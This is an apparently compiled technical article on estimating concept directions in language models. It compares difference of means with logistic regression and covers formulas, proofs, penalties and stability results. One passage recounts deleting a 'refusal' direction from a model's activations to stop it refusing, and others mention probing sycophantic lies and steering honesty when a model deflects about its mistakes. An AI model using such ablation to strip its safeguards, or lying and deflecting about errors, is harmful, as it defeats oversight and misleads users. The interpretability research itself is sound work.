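# Difference of means versus logistic regression for finding concept directions that hold across contexts

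## What a concept direction is and what it is used for

A concept direction is a vector that represents one concept, such as truth or positive sentiment, inside a language model. Researchers estimate it from examples with and without the concept. They use it to detect the concept in a text, to push the model towards the concept, or to remove the concept from the model's computation. The two most common estimators are the difference of means, which subtracts the average of one group of examples from the average of the other, and logistic regression, which trains a classifier and uses its weights as the direction. The two methods can produce quite different directions from the same data, and the direction that classifies better is often less effective for changing what the model does.

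### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. At a given layer, the residual stream is the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 entries.

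An activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and moving it along a direction changes its entries in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts along such directions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims under that name: simple classifiers can read a concept from the activations, moving the activations along certain directions steers the output, and an activation is a sum of such directions. A vector may work for reading a concept but not for steering the output. The hypothesis also may not fit every concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that the effects of steering along a straight line are less clear when a concept's geometry departs from the hypothesis.

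Researchers define a concept such as truth by labelled examples, because nobody can derive its direction from first principles. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a widely used dataset from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with true statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and false ones such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". They took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false statement for each. They chose countries for the false statements at the same frequencies as in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than one ending in another country.

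To decide which activation to record, they ran a LLaMA-2 model on a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced individual activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. They then measured how far each replacement moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing activations over the statement's last word and full stop had a strong effect. For each statement, they recorded the activation over the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they plotted these activations along the two axes of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

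### Three uses of a direction

To detect a concept, one multiplies the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A high score means the concept is probably present. A direction used this way is called a probe, and it doesn't change the model. A truth probe could detect lies from the model's internal state instead of its words.

Steering changes the model's computation by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, without altering its weights. One can test a truth direction by adding it while the model processes "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" and checking whether the model then treats the statement as true. A direction counts as causal if moving the activations along it changes the model's behaviour as a change in the concept itself would.

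Removal deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and keeps the rest. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which Arditi and colleagues stopped a model from refusing. They took the difference of means between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then deleted that direction from its activations.

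A direction that works for one of these tasks may not work for another. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, about real and invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). A difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering with the same vector made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. The result comes from a single model, and recognising an invented name differs from declining to answer, so the vector may have failed partly because the two tasks involved different concepts. The choice of estimator cannot fully explain the failure, because difference of means is usually the better estimator for steering. In the same model, however, a single vector could both detect whether JSON was plain or inside code fences and switch the format.

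A direction can also be good for detecting a concept but not for removing it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a truth probe on several kinds of statement at once, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated the procedure, and the first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each classified truth well. Deleting a direction that classified truth well had therefore left enough information for the next probe to do the same.

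### Contexts

The context of a concept is the topic, template, persona or task in which it appears. For truth, statements about cities are one context, their negations ("The city of Hanoi is not in Poland") are another, and claims about the meanings of Spanish words are a third. A held-out context is absent from the data used to find the direction. It is a harder test than held-out examples, such as new cities in the same template, because everything the template kept constant may change. A context-general direction is one that still represents the same concept in held-out contexts.

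The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, a probe no better than chance has 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round has 0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so shifting all the scores by the same amount, as often happens when the template changes, does not change it.

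The same probe can separate true from false statements almost perfectly in one context and rank them in reverse in another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic-regression probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Their high scores on affirmative statements did not reveal this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

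A probe can fail in a held-out context even when the model has a general direction. Ying and colleagues found AUROCs of about 0.55 when they applied probes for ordinary truth to sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all their contexts together did well on each of them, so a general direction existed that training on a narrower set had missed.

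### Nuisance features

A nuisance feature is anything that varies in the activations other than the concept. Some nuisance features are correlated with the label. The clearest example among the city statements is statement probability, since true sentences tend to be likely ones. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. A direction that mixes truth with probability would therefore classify the affirmative statements well and the negated ones badly. An estimator given only affirmative statements has little means of distinguishing the two features.

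Other nuisance features vary independently of the label. City size is one, because each city appears in one true statement and one false one. Hanoi, for example, is placed in Vietnam in one and in Poland in the other. The activations may well still encode city size. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that numeric properties, such as a town's population, lie along directions in activation space. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) reports a linear readout for population with an R² of 0.894 on test data, meaning it accounted for about 89% of the variance. Pushing activations along that readout's direction did not change the model's answers consistently, which is another case of a direction that detects a feature without controlling it. City size serves here as an illustration, and how strongly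 it is encoded at the full stop of Marks and Tegmark's sentences would need to be measured.

### The two estimators in one picture

The difference of means is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, so it depends only on the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression fits a classifier to the individual examples. It gives each entry of the activation a weight, turns the weighted sum into a probability that the statement is true, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The list of weights is the direction, and it is at right angles to the plane on which the classifier is undecided.

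Suppose activations had two dimensions, with truth running along the horizontal axis and city size along a diagonal, up and to the right. The false statements form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal, centred at (0, 0), and the true statements form a cloud of the same shape centred at (3, 0). The difference of means is (3, 0), which is horizontal, so it recovers the truth direction exactly.

That line is poor for sorting the statements, though. "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", a false statement about a very large city, might lie at (2, 2), and a true statement about a much smaller city at (1, −2). On the horizontal scale, the false statement scores higher, 2 to 1. The best dividing plane (a line, in two dimensions) runs through the gap between the clouds, parallel to their length, and its normal points down and to the right, along (1, −1). A point's score along that normal is its first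 coordinate minus its second. The false statement now gets 0 and the true one gets 3. All the other false statements on the long axis of their cloud also get 0, and all the other true ones on theirs get 3, so city size no longer affects the score.

Logistic regression therefore tilts towards (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the direction in which truth moves the activations. The tilt makes it a better detector, but a step along (1, −1) equals two steps along the truth direction minus one step along the size direction, so steering with it pushes the model towards "small city" as well as "true". If the clouds were round, the two estimators would give the same direction. Marks and Tegmark use a similar hypothetical example to show that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when no nuisance feature is correlated with truth.

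In one respect, the drawing makes the difference of means look better than it is, because city size has the same average in both clouds. Statement probability has a different average in each cloud, so the line between their centres points partly along probability as well as truth.

### History

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of correcting a difference of means for the spread within each group in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936). He wanted the weighted sum of four flower measurements that best separated species of iris relative to the variation within a species, as Mardia recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023). In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers against reading such weights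 as a map of where a signal originates, because a classifier can put large weights on channels that contain no signal. They argued that a brain-computer interface needs an accurate reading, whereas a surgeon needs to know which tissue produces the signal. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues brought classifier directions to image networks as "concept activation vectors" in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied the neuroimaging warning to these vectors in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the difference of means with logistic regression in language models, and named the former "mass-mean probing".

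### What separates the two estimators

Both estimators are still in everyday use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) lists them, along with the difference of means in its corrected form, as minimal and standard methods. Choosing between them depends on three questions:

- Which nuisance features does each estimator pick up along with the concept?
- Which direction still works in contexts that were absent from its data?
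- Which direction changes the model's behaviour in the intended way when someone steers with it?

A single vector is not necessarily the best for all three. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the plain to the corrected difference of means in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was closer to the plain difference of means than the direction that detected best was.

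## How the two directions are computed and when they coincide

When the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data gives the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of that covariance, the matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. The two directions therefore coincide when this variation is equal in every direction. Real probes are trained on far fewer examples, and then the penalty on the weights also affects the angle between the two directions.

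### The formulas

Suppose there are n labelled statements. Statement i has an activation xᵢ, which is a vector of d numbers, and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ the average of the false ones. The difference of means is

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀

If the statements come in pairs, such as one putting a city in the right country and one putting it in the wrong country, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector as the difference of means.

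Logistic regression gives each statement a score w·xᵢ + b: the sum of the activation's entries, weighted by w, plus an intercept, b, that shifts all the scores equally. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into pᵢ, the predicted probability that the statement is true. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (ρ/2)‖w‖²

The first part, the logistic loss, is close to zero when the probabilities match the labels and large when the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong label. The second part is the L2 penalty, in which ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ρ sets the strength. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with no penalty on the intercept. The minimum has no closed formula, so a program approaches it in small steps. Much software takes C instead of ρ, where ρ = 1/(nC) and n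 is the number of examples, so the common setting C = 1 means a weaker penalty when there are more examples.

The Fisher discriminant uses the within-class covariance, S. To estimate it, one subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class and records how every pair of entries varies together in what remains. Fisher's criterion is the ratio

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀSw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the average scores of the two classes, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which requires Sw to be a multiple of Δ. The solution, up to its length, is

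w = S⁻¹Δ

In the earlier picture of the city statements, Δ was (3, 0). Suppose each cloud has a variance of 5 along both axes and a covariance of 4 between them, which stretches it along the diagonal. The Fisher direction is then (5, −4), about 39 degrees from Δ. Multiplying (5, −4) by S gives (9, 0), a multiple of Δ, which confirms the direction.

Marks and Tegmark use S⁻¹Δ to classify new statements from the training dataset and Δ to classify statements from any other dataset, because a correction for the spread in one dataset may not suit another. They see Δ as the candidate for the truth direction and S⁻¹Δ as a way to place a good decision boundary.

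### Why logistic regression finds the Fisher direction for Gaussian classes

Marks and Tegmark prove in four steps that the logistic direction equals the Fisher direction when activations for true and false statements follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance S, and the logistic regression has no penalty and unlimited data. They measure activations from the midpoint between the class means, so the true statements are centred on θ, the false ones on −θ, and Δ = 2θ.

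1. Make the clouds round. Multiply every activation by S^(−1/2), the matrix that rescales the clouds until their variance is 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening. The new activations z = S^(−1/2)x form round clouds centred on m and −m, where m = S^(−1/2)θ.
2. Rewrite the score. Since w·x = v·z with v = S^(1/2)w, a classifier with weights w on the old activations has exactly the same scores, and the same loss, as one with weights v on the new ones. It is enough to find the best v.
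3. Show that the best v lies along m. Split v into a part along m and a part u at right angles to it. Because the clouds are round and their centres lie on the line through m, u·z averages zero in both classes and is independent of the label and of the rest of the score. It only adds noise. The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, so adding noise with a mean of zero raises the average loss. The best u is therefore zero.
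4. Convert back. S^(1/2)w is now a multiple of S^(−1/2)θ. Multiplying both sides by S^(−1/2) shows that w is a multiple of S⁻¹θ, and hence of S⁻¹Δ.

The printed theorem omits the minus sign of the loss and fixes the length of w at 1. Whitening changes lengths, so the proof works only if w can have any length, as in ordinary logistic regression.

A second derivation also gives the length of w. The logarithm of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities at x is a difference of two quadratic expressions with the same S, so the quadratic terms cancel, leaving (S⁻¹Δ)·x and a constant. The logistic model is therefore exactly right for such data, with w = S⁻¹Δ. If one class is more common, only the intercept changes. Sadeghi and Becker add that no other score, linear or not, can have a higher AUROC under these assumptions.

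If within-class variation is equal in all directions, S is a multiple of the identity matrix, and S⁻¹Δ points the same way as Δ. More generally, the two directions coincide whenever SΔ is a multiple of Δ, which means that variation along Δ is uncorrelated with variation in any direction perpendicular to it. In the city example, replacing the covariance of 4 with zero would be enough. The directions would then agree even if the clouds were a hundred times wider along one axis than along the other. A nuisance feature makes the two directions differ when its direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to Δ.

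### What the penalty does

At the minimum of L, all its derivatives are zero, which gives two equations:

ρw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

The first equation holds at any penalty strength. In it, the weight vector is a sum of the training activations, each weighted in proportion to its error, the difference between its label and its predicted probability.

When ρ is very large, the weights are close to zero and every statement gets nearly the same probability. By the second equation, that probability must be the mean label, ȳ (0.5 if half the statements are true). To first order, then,

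w ≈ (1/(ρn)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)xᵢ

Each true statement enters this sum with weight 1 − ȳ and each false one with weight −ȳ. There are nȳ true statements, with mean μ₁, and n(1 − ȳ) false ones, with mean μ₀, so the sum equals nȳ(1 − ȳ)(μ₁ − μ₀). As the penalty grows, the logistic probe's weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of the difference of means, Δ.

This result requires a free intercept. Without one, the common probability would be 0.5 whatever the mix of labels. If the numbers of true and false statements were unequal, the sum would include a multiple of the average activation, which has nothing to do with truth. Subtracting the overall mean from the activations first avoids this problem.

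The opposite limit, where the penalty shrinks towards zero, matters when the data are separable, meaning that some plane separates all the true training statements from all the false ones. As Gao and colleagues point out, such data have no best unpenalised classifier, because once w and b classify every statement correctly, doubling them makes every prediction more confident, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. Any penalty makes the solution finite, and a weaker penalty gives a longer w.

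As w lengthens, the error of a correctly classified example falls exponentially with its score. The few examples nearest the boundary soon have far larger errors than the rest, so w is in effect a weighted sum of those few. In the limit, w is perpendicular to the maximum-margin separator, the separating plane farthest from its nearest training example. Marks and Tegmark cite this result from Soudry and colleagues (2018), who studied logistic regression trained by gradient descent on separable data. Moving a typical true statement further from the boundary would change the difference of means but not the maximum-margin direction.

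Probing data are usually linearly separable because activations have so many entries. A linear function separates the classes if it gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. Finding such a function for n statements with d-entry activations means solving n equations in d + 1 unknowns, which are the d weights and an intercept. If n is no larger than d + 1, a solution exists for any labels, barring an exact affine dependence among the activations. With 1,000 statements and 4,096 entries, a plane could separate the two groups even if the labels were random.

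Gao and colleagues checked this on six datasets at 28 layers each. They standardised the activations and trained a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier, with almost no penalty. It reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases, ranging from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, to all 28 for a set of sarcastic and sincere headlines. The solver sometimes stopped before converging, so a few of the other 16 cases may also have been separable. In the separable cases, a probe with a very weak penalty would approach the maximum-margin direction, and the Gaussian theorem would no longer describe it.

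### The shrinkage family

The inverse of S causes a related problem. An S estimated from n statements has at most n − 2 directions with any variance, so when n is smaller than d it is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix I:

w(λ) = (S + λI)⁻¹Δ, rescaled to length 1

This defines a family of directions, one for each positive λ. Consider a direction in which the within-class variance is e, one of the principal axes of the cloud. The formula divides the component of Δ along that axis by e + λ. When λ is small, the components along high-variance axes shrink much more than the others. When λ is much larger than every variance, all the components shrink about equally, and w(λ) points along Δ. In the city example, w(λ) is proportional to (5 + λ, −4):

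| λ | Direction | Angle to the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −4) | 39° |
| 5 | (10, −4) | 22° |
| 50 | (55, −4) | 4° |
| very large | towards (1, 0) | towards 0° |

Sadeghi and Becker use this family to compare detection with steering. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry (5 in the city example). At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and the covariance of a round cloud with the same total variance have equal weight.

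As λ goes to zero, w(λ) approaches the direction of the Fisher discriminant if S is invertible. If S is singular, it approaches the direction of the part of Δ along which training examples of the same class do not differ. This is because multiplying w(λ) by λ changes only its length and gives each component of Δ a factor of λ/(e + λ), which goes to zero where e is positive and stays at 1 where e is zero. In the limiting direction, all true training statements share one score and all false ones share another. The variance within each class is zero only because there are too few examples to show any, and the scores of new statements will vary. This limit also generally differs from the maximum-margin direction, which only requires the nearest examples to be equally far from the boundary.

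Penalised logistic regression stays close to the family when its penalty is fairly strong. Such a penalty keeps the probabilities near ȳ, where a straight line approximates the logistic function well. Substituting that line into the first equation for the minimum gives w(λ), with λ = ρ/(ȳ(1 − ȳ)), or 4ρ if half the statements are true. As the penalty weakens and the probabilities approach 0 and 1, the approximation fails and the probe moves towards the maximum-margin direction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore draw conclusions only about the family itself, not about trained probes.

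The same correspondence shows why a fixed penalty can have very different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker found that τ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, because Gemma's activations are much longer. With balanced classes, a penalty of ρ = 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.04. That is about four times τ in Llama, a substantial penalty, and about a hundred-thousandth of τ in Gemma, which is practically none.

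### Standardised activations

To avoid this dependence on scale, many researchers standardise the activations before training a probe. For each entry j, they subtract the mean over the training examples and divide by the standard deviation, sⱼ. Gao and colleagues do this to keep a few very high-variance entries from dominating the choice of penalty.

The resulting weights apply to standardised activations. To use them on the original activations, one divides each weight by the sⱼ used to standardise that entry and adjusts the intercept. Skipping this step can badly distort a comparison. Suppose that one entry has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10. Standardised weights of (1, 1) are at 45 degrees to the first axis, but in the original coordinates they become (1, 0.1), which is about 6 degrees from it.

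Standardising can change the probe itself even after this conversion. It doesn't affect the Fisher discriminant when S is invertible, because the inverse covariance already accounts for each entry's scale. But the penalty applies to the standardised weights, so it penalises the original weight of an entry more heavily when that entry has a large standard deviation. Under a strong penalty, the weights on standardised activations tend to Δⱼ/sⱼ, which becomes Δⱼ/sⱼ² after conversion. This is the difference of means with each entry divided by its variance, a crude form of Fisher's correction that ignores correlations between entries. A strong penalty leads back to Δ only on unstandardised activations or when all the entries have the same variance.

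A step of one unit in standardised entry j is a step of sⱼ in the original entry, so converting a step back means multiplying by sⱼ, whereas converting a weight means dividing by it. The standardised difference of means, treated as a step, therefore converts back to exactly Δ.

### How closely the directions agree in practice

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so even a moderate cosine between the two computed directions means that they are related.

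Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found some of the closest agreement between the two directions in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B answer 50 emotionally difficult messages under both compassionate and dismissive instructions. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response and computed the difference-of-means and logistic regression directions at every layer. The mean cosine between the two directions across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen for compassion. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees.

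Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower figure to overlap: honest and dishonest responses were harder to separate in Qwen, so logistic regression rotated the decision boundary to classify more of them correctly. But overlap alone does not cause such a rotation in the Gaussian case. Moving the two clouds closer together along the same line increases their overlap without changing the angle between S⁻¹Δ and Δ, which depends on the clouds' shape and their orientation relative to Δ. A strong nuisance feature at a slant to Δ would produce both the overlap and the rotation, and perhaps did in Qwen. The scale of Qwen's activations cannot be the whole explanation, since the same model gave 0.98 for compassion with the same penalty setting, C = 1.

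In other data the directions are much further apart. Sadeghi and Becker report cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 (angles of about 63 to 76 degrees) between the difference of means and the end of the shrinkage family that detects best. They used the last token of varied texts, which were answers to trivia-like questions and reviews of restaurants and shops. Herbster and colleagues averaged over whole responses, which removes much of the variation between tokens, and their opposite instructions probably produced a large and consistent shift. Either could explain why their directions agreed more closely, but the studies also differ in models, concepts and sample sizes, and only one of them trained a logistic probe.

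Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects on a model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered the model about equally well. Much of each vector may have had little influence on the behaviour.

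### How much the directions vary between samples

If a direction represents a concept, a second sample of examples should give roughly the same direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. In each language, they collected 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They used ten topics to choose a layer. They repeatedly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, computed a direction from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions. No topic appeared in both groups, so a shared topic could not raise the agreement.

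They trained the logistic probes on standardised activations with C = 1 and converted the weights back before comparing them. For English, the average cosines over twenty splits were:

| Model | Activation | Difference of means | Logistic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | final token | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | average over tokens | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | final token | 0.88 | 0.68 |
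| Gemma 4 E4B | average over tokens | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 12B | final token | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 12B | average over tokens | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| AfroLlama V1 | final token | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| AfroLlama V1 | average over tokens | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The difference of means was more stable than the logistic weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and type of activation for which Said and colleagues had a result. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. The other six were all from Hausa or Yoruba, where both estimators often did poorly. For example, in Yoruba, with the final token of Gemma 4 E2B, the difference of means had a cosine of 0.11 and the logistic weights −0.02, with an interval for the gap from −0.27 to 0.51. The intervals are approximate and based on 15 topics. Said and colleagues also chose each layer for the stability of the difference of means, which favours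 that estimator. They did not repeat the comparison at layers chosen for the stability of the logistic weights, or with other penalties.

The probes classified messages accurately even when their weights were unstable. At the layer where weights from the two groups had a cosine of 0.18, a probe trained on the ten other topics classified 94% of the messages correctly. Said and colleagues suggest that different topics may offer different clues to sentiment, and that many boundaries can classify the same messages well, but they did not test either explanation.

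Sampling error may be another reason. Averaging reduces this error in Δ, but multiplying by an inverse covariance enlarges the error along axes with little measured variance. The covariance S is also hard to estimate from groups of only 56 or 64 messages, because it contains more than eight million distinct numbers for activations with 4,096 entries. A weakly penalised probe avoids estimating S, but it depends on the few messages nearest the boundary, which change from sample to sample.

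Gao and colleagues give a rough way to estimate noise from such cosines. If a direction combines a part of length a that every sample shares with a random part of length s, the directions from two independent samples have a cosine of about a²/(a² + s²). A cosine of 0.72 means the random part has about 0.4 times the squared length of the shared part. At 0.18, it has about 4.5 times the squared length, so most of the weight vector is noise.

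A direction can be stable across groups without representing the concept. With activations averaged over tokens, Said and colleagues found a layer of AfroLlama where the Yoruba sentiment directions from different groups had a cosine of 0.94. The sentiment direction at that layer also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They excluded such layers from the comparison.

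### Whether a tuned penalty makes logistic directions stable

*RAPTOR* argues that logistic regression is unstable partly because of poor settings. Its method standardises the activations, tries 100 penalty strengths, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and retrains the probe with it. Gao and colleagues compared this method with a fixed penalty equivalent to C = 1 and with the difference of means, on six datasets and six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

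At each model's best layer, the tuned probe was on average 4.0 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means and 3.1 points more accurate than the fixed-penalty probe. The fixed-penalty probe, which used an ordinary default setting, was therefore less than one point better on average than the difference of means. On the Common dataset, it was worse than the difference of means in all six models, while the tuned probe was better in all six. In the smallest Qwen model, for example, the fixed-penalty probe scored 65.2% on Common, the difference of means 68.6%, and the tuned probe 71.6%. Part of the tuned probe's lead may come from its threshold, since the difference of means placed its boundary halfway between the two class means. AUROC, which needs no threshold, would have shown how much of the lead comes from the direction.

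To measure stability, they dropped a random 20% of the examples and recomputed the direction, repeating this twenty times for each layer in three of the models. For logistic regression, the median cosine between runs was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one, and tuning improved stability in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The difference of means was still more stable on average across layers. At the most stable layer, the median rounded to 1.00 for both tuned logistic regression and the difference of means.

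These cosines are not comparable with those of Said and colleagues, because two runs that each keep 80% of the same examples share about four fifths of their data, whereas the sentiment experiment used separate topics. The high values in *RAPTOR* show that the direction does not depend on a handful of examples, but a new set of topics could still change it considerably.

Gao and colleagues also offer a theory of how the penalty affects the shared and random parts of a direction. The theory assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, in which case the difference of means and the logistic direction would be the same with unlimited data. It can therefore explain why the right penalty reduces noise, but it does not cover the tilt that unequal variation produces, which more data would not remove.

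## Which nuisance features enter each direction

The difference of means includes every nuisance feature whose average differs between the two classes, in proportion to the size of that difference. A logistic probe includes a nuisance feature if the feature helps predict the label given everything else in the activation, which can happen even when its average is the same in both classes. Either direction can contain less nuisance than the other, depending on the data.

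### When the nuisance feature is unrelated to the label

Suppose activations have two dimensions and truth runs along the horizontal axis, with true statements on average 4 units to the right of false ones. City size runs along (0.6, 0.8), at 53 degrees to the truth axis. City size has the same average for true and false statements, and a variance of 9 within each class. Random noise adds a variance of 1 in every direction.

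The difference of means is (4, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. City size still affects the scores, because one unit along (0.6, 0.8) is also 0.6 units along the truth axis. Within a class, the scores have a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.6² = 4.24, so their standard deviation is 2.06. For Gaussian scores, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where the gap is the distance between the class averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here the gap is 4, so the AUROC is Φ(1.37), or 0.915.

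The Fisher discriminant can replace the probe because the two coincide for Gaussian data with a shared covariance. The within-class covariance S has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and S⁻¹Δ points along (0.676, −0.432), about 33 degrees from the truth direction. This vector is the truth direction (1, 0) minus 0.54 times the city-size direction (0.6, 0.8). Its AUROC is 0.990.

Subtracting city size from the probe's vector makes its scores nearly independent of city size. An extra unit of city size raises the score by only 0.06 with the probe's vector, (0.676, −0.432), compared with 0.6 with the difference of means, scaled to (1, 0). The difference of means is more sensitive to city size even though its vector has no city-size component.

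More generally, if the noise has a variance of 1 and the nuisance feature has a variance of v and lies at an angle φ to the concept, the probe is

concept − [v cos φ / (1 + v)] × nuisance

where both directions have length 1. The coefficient is zero only if the nuisance feature is perpendicular to the concept or does not vary. As v grows, the probe turns until it is perpendicular to the nuisance feature, which in this example takes it 37 degrees from truth. If city size lay only 10 degrees from truth, the limit would be 80 degrees.

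Non-perpendicular feature directions like these may be common in language models. Marks and Tegmark point to the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

### When the nuisance feature is correlated with the label

Now we replace city size with statement probability, which we assume runs along the vertical axis, perpendicular to truth. True statements average 3 units higher on this axis than false ones. The difference of means is therefore (4, 3), which is 37 degrees from the truth direction, regardless of how much the two features vary within each class.

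The probe depends on that variation. Because the two axes are perpendicular and uncorrelated within each class, S⁻¹Δ divides each average difference by the variance on its axis. If the variance is 1 on the truth axis and 10 on the probability axis, the probe is (4, 0.3), only 4 degrees from truth. With the variances swapped, the probe is (0.4, 3), which is 82 degrees from truth and responds almost entirely to probability.

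A new context can reverse the correlation, as negation does for the city statements. The class averages then differ by (4, −3), but the directions stay the same. Each pair of AUROCs in the table lists the one for the difference of means first and the one for the probe second.

| Variance of truth | Variance of probability | Probe's angle to truth | AUROC in the original context | AUROC after the reversal |
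|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4° | 0.957 and 0.998 | 0.68 and 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 37° | over 0.999 for both | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| 10 | 1 | 82° | 0.913 and 0.989 | 0.65 and 0.05 |

The probe scores at least as well as the difference of means in every row for the original context. After the reversal, it does much better in the first row and equally well in the second, but in the third it ranks 95% of pairs the wrong way round. Its AUROC in the original context barely differs between the three rows, so this failure can't be predicted from it. The probe gives the nuisance feature more weight than the concept if the feature varies less than the concept within each class, and little weight if it varies more, because it is then an unreliable indicator of the label.

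A nuisance feature can also be both slanted and correlated with the label. In the city-size example, suppose true statements are about cities that are 3 units larger on average. The difference of means becomes (4, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.8, 2.4), about 22 degrees above the truth axis, and the probe lies 27 degrees below it. The angles are similar, but when the correlation with city size reverses, the AUROC of the difference of means falls from 0.95 to 0.61, and that of the probe only from 0.995 to 0.97. City size varies so much within each class that the probe's scores hardly depend on it.

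### Predictive value and variance

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, express the contrast between the estimators as a difference in what each one maximises. For a direction of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between the scores and the label, and let V be the total variance of the scores. With balanced classes,

R² × V = (gap between the class averages)² / 4

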